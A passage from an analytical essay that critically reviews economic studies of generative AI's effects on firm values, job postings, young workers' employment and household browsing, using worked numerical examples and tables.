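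Actual profits rose too. The researchers measure them by gross profitability, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what a firm sells, divided by its assets. Through the third quarter of 2024, gross profitability rose by 0.13 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, compared with average gross profitability of 5.8% a quarter. Gross profit usually doesn't subtract spending on administration, marketing and research, where many exposed employees work, so it would miss much of any saving on those employees.

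Eisfeldt and colleagues found no significant change in forecast or actual revenue, and take this as a sign that the profits came from lower costs. I don't think this is strong evidence.

The estimate for 2023 is a rise in sales of about 4% of the previous year's revenue, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −12% to +19%. A sales increase of a few percent could explain the higher profits, but this test is too imprecise to detect it.

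### Does the method favor substitution?

Dessaint's objection that a score based on time saved may favor substitution still applies when exposure is split into core and supplemental parts, because a task that ChatGPT improves without making it faster scores 0 whether it is core or supplemental.

Still, the score does not guarantee that job postings for exposed occupations will fall. Suppose that ChatGPT cuts the hours needed for a translation by 20% and the price falls by the same percentage. Translators will have more work if customers order over 25% more translations. Eisfeldt and colleagues could therefore have found an increase in postings, but they found a decline. The objection casts more doubt on whether the study captures all the ways AI helps workers than on whether postings fell.

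Dessaint's other objection is harder to answer. Substitution and complementarity should both make a firm more valuable, as Eisfeldt and colleagues themselves argue. But their estimate for the effect of exposure on returns is

$$0.380 - 1.937\,S_f$$

where $S_f$ is the supplemental share of the firm's exposure. If all of a firm's exposure is supplemental, the effect is −1.557, which means that one more standard deviation of exposure lowers the return by 12 percentage points. The estimates for earnings forecasts and profitability also turn negative. Taken literally, complementarity destroys value.

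The 12-point loss is an extrapolation far beyond the data, because probably no firm has a supplemental share near 1. The average share across firms is 0.205, with a standard deviation of 0.068, so a share of 1 is almost 12 standard deviations above the average.

The change of sign is not. The effect on returns reaches zero at a share of 0.196, and the median firm's share is 0.192. This table applies the published coefficients to firms at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of supplemental share, again per standard deviation of exposure:

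| Outcome | Share of 0.134 | Share of 0.192 | Share of 0.292 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after ChatGPT's release | +0.9 points | +0.1 points | −1.4 points |
| Forecast of 2023 earnings per share | +15 cents | +13 cents | +9 cents |
| Gross profitability | +0.22 points | +0.11 points | −0.09 points |

For returns, then, Dessaint's puzzle applies to roughly half the firms in the sample. It applies to a smaller group for profitability, and to almost none for the 2023 forecasts. (The exact crossing points are uncertain, and the returns regression gives large firms more weight, while these percentiles count all firms equally.)

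One possible explanation is that workers captured the gains, since wages rose in occupations with supplemental exposure. That could explain why shareholders gained nothing, but it's less clear why they would lose. Another is that firms with a high supplemental share were concentrated in industries whose stocks did poorly during those two weeks for other reasons. This regression doesn't control for industry, so it can't rule this out. The firm-level results support the link between core exposure and higher value much better than they support treating supplemental exposure as complementarity.

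### Owners and exposed workers

Eisfeldt and colleagues conclude that owners gained relative to workers, because exposed firms became more valuable while job postings and wages fell in exposed occupations. Both findings are relative, so they don't establish a total gain for shareholders or a total loss for employees, and the study doesn't compare the two in dollars.

The argument also depends on workers and competitors not absorbing all the gains. A more productive architect could demand a raise or move to a rival firm, and rivals with the same tools could cut their prices, as in Knesl's model. Eisfeldt and colleagues cite research showing that many employers have enough power over wages to resist such demands, and that competition between US firms has weakened. The price reaction is some evidence that investors expected firms to keep part of the gains. We can't tell from it how large a part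 they expected, and any estimate of job losses depends heavily on that share.

### How many jobs does a 5% gain imply?

This example uses invented numbers and is not from the study. A firm is worth 100, earns 5 a year and pays 30 a year in wages. Its value rises by 5%, about the size of the gap between the most and least exposed firms. If investors still pay 20 times earnings, they must expect 0.25 more profit a year. If all of that comes from lower wages, the firm has to cut its wage bill by 0.25/30, or about 0.8%.

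That figure assumes that the firm keeps all the savings, that AI is free and that the savings start at once. More generally, the cut in the wage bill is

$$s = \frac{r\,\Delta V\,(1+r)^{N}}{k\,(1-c)\,W}$$

where $\Delta V$ is the gain in value (5), $W$ is the wage bill (30) and $r$ is the return investors require (5%). The firm spends a fraction $c$ of the wages it saves on AI, keeps a fraction $k$ of what remains, and waits $N$ years for the savings to begin.

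| Share of savings kept | Cost of AI, as a share of wages saved | Delay | Cut in the wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | None | 0.8% |
| Half | 0 | None | 1.7% |
| Half | Half | None | 3.3% |
| Half | Half | 10 years | 5.4% |
| A quarter | Half | 10 years | 10.9% |

The same 5% gain is therefore compatible with a cut of 1% or 11%. It is also compatible with no cut, if the extra profit comes from higher sales or if investors accept a lower return. A smaller wage bill need not mean a proportional cut in jobs, because the firm might pay people less or cut jobs that pay more than average.

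The cost of AI is especially hard to estimate. Dessaint asked what ChatGPT will cost in the future, how often firms will have to upgrade their systems and how much AI's mistakes will cost them. In the Atlanta Fed talk, Schubert described a study of what companies tell investors about their AI spending. The companies most often mention outside vendors and consultants, computing hardware, custom models and data preparation. They do much of this spending before AI saves them any money.

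Share prices also imply much smaller savings than the exposure scores do. The most exposed fifth of firms score about 18 points higher on average than the least exposed fifth. If employees did every exposed task in half the time, that difference would be worth about 9% of wages, or 2.8 a year for the firm in the example. The price gap implies only 0.25, less than a tenth as much. Investors may have expected slow adoption, high costs or strong competition, or they may have underestimated the technology. Schubert's rough estimate that 2023 models could provide $1 trillion a year in labor value comes from the same kind of calculation as the 2.8, so it also leaves out what firms would spend on AI and what they would pass on to customers and employees.

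## How the findings are used and tested in the debate over AI and jobs

### How others cite the study

The headline of an August 2023 Bloomberg News story, *AI Study Says Stocks Already Pricing a Job-Replacement Premium*, goes beyond the ChatGPT study in two ways. First, it refers to job replacement, but Eisfeldt and colleagues took no position at the time on whether AI would replace workers. The story also describes the firms' workforces as "ripest for AI streamlining", although the exposure score only counts tasks that ChatGPT could speed up. Second, "premium" suggests that these firms will keep earning higher returns than others, whereas the study measured a one-off rise in prices.

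In later drafts, Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that generative AI substitutes for labour, so "job replacement" is now closer to their view. Mirova, an asset manager, presents their paper to investors as a study of generative AI "as a labour-saving technology". That description fits the 2024 draft's conclusion but would be wrong for the exposure score.

Some academic citations also blur the distinction between automatability and job loss. Borri and colleagues cite the price gap of about 5% accurately, but they class the study's occupation scores among measures that amount to a "technical automatability score or labor-displacement forecast". The scores do measure technical automatability, but they don't forecast displacement, because a high score need not mean that jobs disappear. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses the study more narrowly, adapting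 its scoring method to websites.

Central-bank researchers also cite the study by Eisfeldt and colleagues, though not mainly for its findings on jobs. The economics index IDEAS lists 12 works that cite it, including a Bank of Italy paper on ChatGPT as a policy adviser and a review of AI in finance from a research and training center for Southeast Asian central banks. Judging by their titles, only four of the 12 are about jobs or earnings.

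### Exposure, adoption and value

Zhang has said little in public about AI and jobs outside co-authored work, such as an article the study's four authors wrote for *Barron's*. Schubert's May 2026 talk at the Atlanta Fed is more informative about how the authors now interpret their results. Schubert complained that public discussion often distorts the word "exposure", which only means that a technology could be useful for a job. It doesn't measure whether people adopt the technology or how much value they get from it.

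To measure adoption, Schubert and co-authors looked for generative AI skills in job postings. One posting, for a product specialist at a real estate fund, listed use of "JLL GPT", apparently an in-house chatbot. By the end of 2024, firms with higher exposure scores mentioned such skills in a larger share of their postings. The link was stronger at firms that already had more workers with technology skills, more managers and more jobs requiring advanced degrees or experience.

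This is good evidence that the 2023 scores identified firms that would use AI, but it doesn't show how AI affected jobs at those firms. A firm that replaces a team with a chatbot may post no jobs. Exposed firms also employ many programmers, and postings for programmers would probably mention AI early anyway.

Schubert went further than the paper by telling the audience that the AMH portfolio got "another bump up" when OpenAI released GPT-4. The paper's 2023 version does not treat that release as a separate event.

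The first audience question was whether Google search and spreadsheets had brought gains just as large. Schubert replied that a tool for summarizing and drafting text would be useful but not transformational. Schubert sees AI agents as different because, since late 2025, they have been able to carry out long chains of steps, such as reading a year of earnings calls from every S&P 500 company overnight. People still have to prepare the data and check the results, which creates some new work.

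Another audience member raised the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something more efficient can increase the total demand for it. Cheaper programming might increase demand for software so much that firms need more programmers. Schubert said the researchers take no strong stance on this and that the answer will differ by occupation and industry. This concession matters because the study's evidence for substitution comes largely from job postings in the first nine months after ChatGPT's release, which may be too short a time for customers to find new uses for cheaper work.

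### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records that cover a much longer period, from January 2021 to June 2026. The records come from the payroll company ADP and include 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month. They sorted occupations into fifths by the AI exposure scores of Eloundou and co-authors, whose scoring rules Eisfeldt and colleagues also used.

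Overall, they found no widespread job losses. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89% of its 2022 level instead of 110%). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

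Several details of the decline fit the ChatGPT study. It comes mainly from less hiring rather than more departures, as Eisfeldt and colleagues' large fall in postings and small fall in employment would suggest. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, as measured from records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use AI to complement their own work. This split is based on how people actually use AI, while the split between core and supplemental tasks is based on O*NET's ratings, so the two are fairly independent evidence that the type of use matters.

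The age difference is harder to explain with any exposure score, because a programmer aged 23 and one aged 50 have the same score. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes better for codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, than for what they learn through practice. If so, an occupation's score is of little use for predicting which of its workers are at risk.

The findings on pay also differ somewhat. The ChatGPT study found lower wages in occupations whose core tasks were exposed, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found adjustment in employment but not in base pay.

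In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do not claim that AI caused the gap. They note that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring also show a gap, but have become more sensitive to the exact method. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), other researchers have found similar effects on young exposed workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only a month before the end of that year, so some of those effects may predate it.

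If workers aged 22 to 25 earn 5% of a firm's wages, employing 19% fewer of them cuts the wage bill by only about 1%. But in the earlier example of a firm worth 100, a 1% cut is enough to justify a 5% rise in value if AI is cheap and the firm keeps most of the savings. Investors could therefore have been right about exposed firms in 2022 without any widespread job losses.

### Whether the price result lasted

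Borri and colleagues provide the most relevant later evidence on share prices. They estimate each firm's AI beta from 13 weeks of returns at a time:

$$r_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \beta_i^{AI} AI_t + \beta_i^{m} r_{m,t} + \epsilon_{i,t}$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the firm's return in week $t$, $r_{m,t}$ is the market's, and $AI_t$ combines the growth in tokens, spending and users on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. A firm with a high AI beta is one whose shares tend to rise in weeks when AI use grows quickly. From March 2024 to March 2026, the fifth of firms with the highest AI betas returned 0.60% a week more than the fifth with the lowest. The gap falls to 0.35%, and is only weakly significant, when the researchers allow for movements in chipmakers' shares.

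Borri and colleagues also looked at 29 model releases by five major developers. In the days after a release, firms with high AI betas outperformed those with low ones by 1.7%, or 0.9% after further adjustments. They describe this as similar to the ChatGPT result. It suggests that investors still revalue firms when better models appear. But the two studies ranked firms differently, so the firms that gained may not be the same.

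Borri and colleagues also calculated AI betas for occupations and compared them with the ChatGPT study's exposure scores for 602 of them. Neither core nor supplemental exposure was significantly related to the betas, and together they explained 0.1% of the variation. The occupations with higher betas tend to involve communication and persuasion, which may become scarce once AI can do the analysis.

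However, this comparison misses differences between firms in the same industry, because the researchers gave each occupation a weighted average of the betas in the industries that employ it. In the ChatGPT study, most of the variation in exposure was between such firms. An exposed insurer could still be outperforming a less exposed one without this test detecting it. Tracking the original portfolio through 2026 would show directly whether more exposed firms are still outperforming.

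The software industry offers a more obvious challenge. Sudheer Chava of Georgia Tech, who moderated the Atlanta Fed session, said investors had expected companies with a lot of data to benefit most from AI. In February and March 2026, many of those companies' shares fell in what people called the "SaaS apocalypse" (SaaS, or software as a service, is software sold by subscription). Chava attributed the fall to Anthropic and OpenAI releasing tools that competed with these companies' products. Chava gave no figures, and other news may have contributed.

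A firm can save on labor and still lose value, as an invented example shows. The earlier firm is worth 100, earns 5 a year and pays 30 in wages. Suppose its sales are 60. AI saves it 5% of its wages, or 1.5, and it keeps half of that, or 0.75. But a rival AI product forces it to cut its prices by 2%, which costs it 1.2. Its profit falls to 4.55, and at 20 times earnings it is worth 91. A small loss of pricing power can outweigh a large saving on labor because sales are usually much bigger than the savings.

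The 2023 ranking probably still identifies firms whose employees do work that AI can help with, but it is a much less reliable guide to which firms gain from AI. It does not account for competition from AI products, which may now matter more than labor costs for firms that sell software or information.

### Unpaid work at home

Wages and share prices don't reflect what people gain by using AI for unpaid tasks, such as planning a trip or helping a child with homework. Blank and colleagues studied these gains with records from Comscore, which gives households software and other benefits in exchange for tracking their browsing. The data cover home computers from 2021 to 2024, but not phones.

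The researchers had a language model list five main activities for each of 160,000 websites and judge how many of those activities ChatGPT could help with or replace. Facebook scored 0 and Wikipedia scored 5. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored 4 or 5, about 11% on average.

Blank and colleagues used exposure in 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, to predict who would start using it. Comparing users with nonusers directly would be misleading, because someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, and the second change would not be an effect of the first. The researchers compared changes in browsing between 2022 and 2024 for 42,886 households with those for others of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area.

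A one-unit increase in the logarithm of exposure raised the chance that a household had tried ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points. It also raised leisure browsing by 2.9% and left time on productive sites unchanged. If ChatGPT adopters account for the whole increase in leisure browsing, the effect on each of them is 0.029/0.019, or about 1.5 in logarithms, which multiplies their leisure browsing time by about 4.5.

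The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 18 times. The estimate is probably also too high, because the records miss households that used ChatGPT only on a phone. In the records, 16% of households had tried it by late 2024, while in a survey from that year 34% of people had used generative AI outside work. If exposure raised adoption by twice as much as recorded, the effect in logarithms would be half as large, and leisure browsing would have roughly doubled.

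Blank and colleagues interpret the result as time that ChatGPT freed up. But time on productive sites did not fall, and total browsing more than tripled by their estimate, so the extra leisure must have come from somewhere other than those sites. Their argument depends on a model of how households divide their time. When people spend longer online for other reasons, such as rainy weather, productive browsing normally grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing. Among adopters it hardly grew at all, and the model attributes the difference to greater efficiency:

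$$(1-\eta)\ln(1+\delta) = 0.68\,g_\ell - g_z = 0.68 \times 1.512 - 0.011 \approx 1.01$$

Here $g_\ell$ and $g_z$ are the changes in the logarithms of leisure and productive time, and $\delta$ is the gain in efficiency. The parameter $\eta$ is below 1 if people spend less time on productive tasks when they can do them faster.

Since $e^{1.01}$ is about 2.75, the researchers estimate a gain of about 175%. If they assume that ChatGPT also makes leisure browsing somewhat better, the estimate falls to 76% with their preferred value of $\eta$. Schubert quoted these two results in Atlanta as a range of 75% to 175%. Other assumptions in the paper give gains from 1% to 176%, and Schubert acknowledged that the estimates are very sensitive to such choices.

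A bigger problem is that these percentages measure $(1+\delta)^{1-\eta}-1$, the paper's "scaled" gain, rather than $\delta$ itself. With the preferred $\eta$ of about 0.84, a scaled gain of 76% means that households became about 32 times as efficient at productive tasks. Every scenario in the paper implies at least a 23-fold improvement. Blank and colleagues compare their range with gains of roughly 25% to 56% in workplace studies, but the two are in different units.

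A 23-fold improvement is hard to believe. In late 2024, households spent 0.4% of their browsing time on ChatGPT, or about 2.5% among those who had ever tried it. Most likely the estimated effect on leisure is far too large, and the model turns it into an even larger effect on efficiency.

The evidence on what people use ChatGPT for is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on the model. In the half hours when households used ChatGPT, productive sites took up 80% of their browsing time, 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used it. Adopters also spent a smaller share of their time on search and news sites, which could eventually lower the share prices of companies that sell advertising there.

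Whatever the gains are, some groups were more likely to get them. This table gives the share of households that had ever used ChatGPT on a home computer:

| Group | Late 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Old | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |

Blank and colleagues call this a widening "generative AI divide". From 2023 to 2024, the gap in ChatGPT use grew from 7.8 to 13.5 percentage points between young and old households, and from 4.9 to 7.0 points between high-income and low-income households. The relative gap between young and old hardly changed, as young households were about 2.2 times as likely as old ones to have used ChatGPT in 2023 and 2.3 times as likely in 2024. The ratio between high and low incomes fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Gaps in percentage points usually grow early in the spread of a technology, when few people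 in any group have it, so two years of data can't show whether this divide will last.
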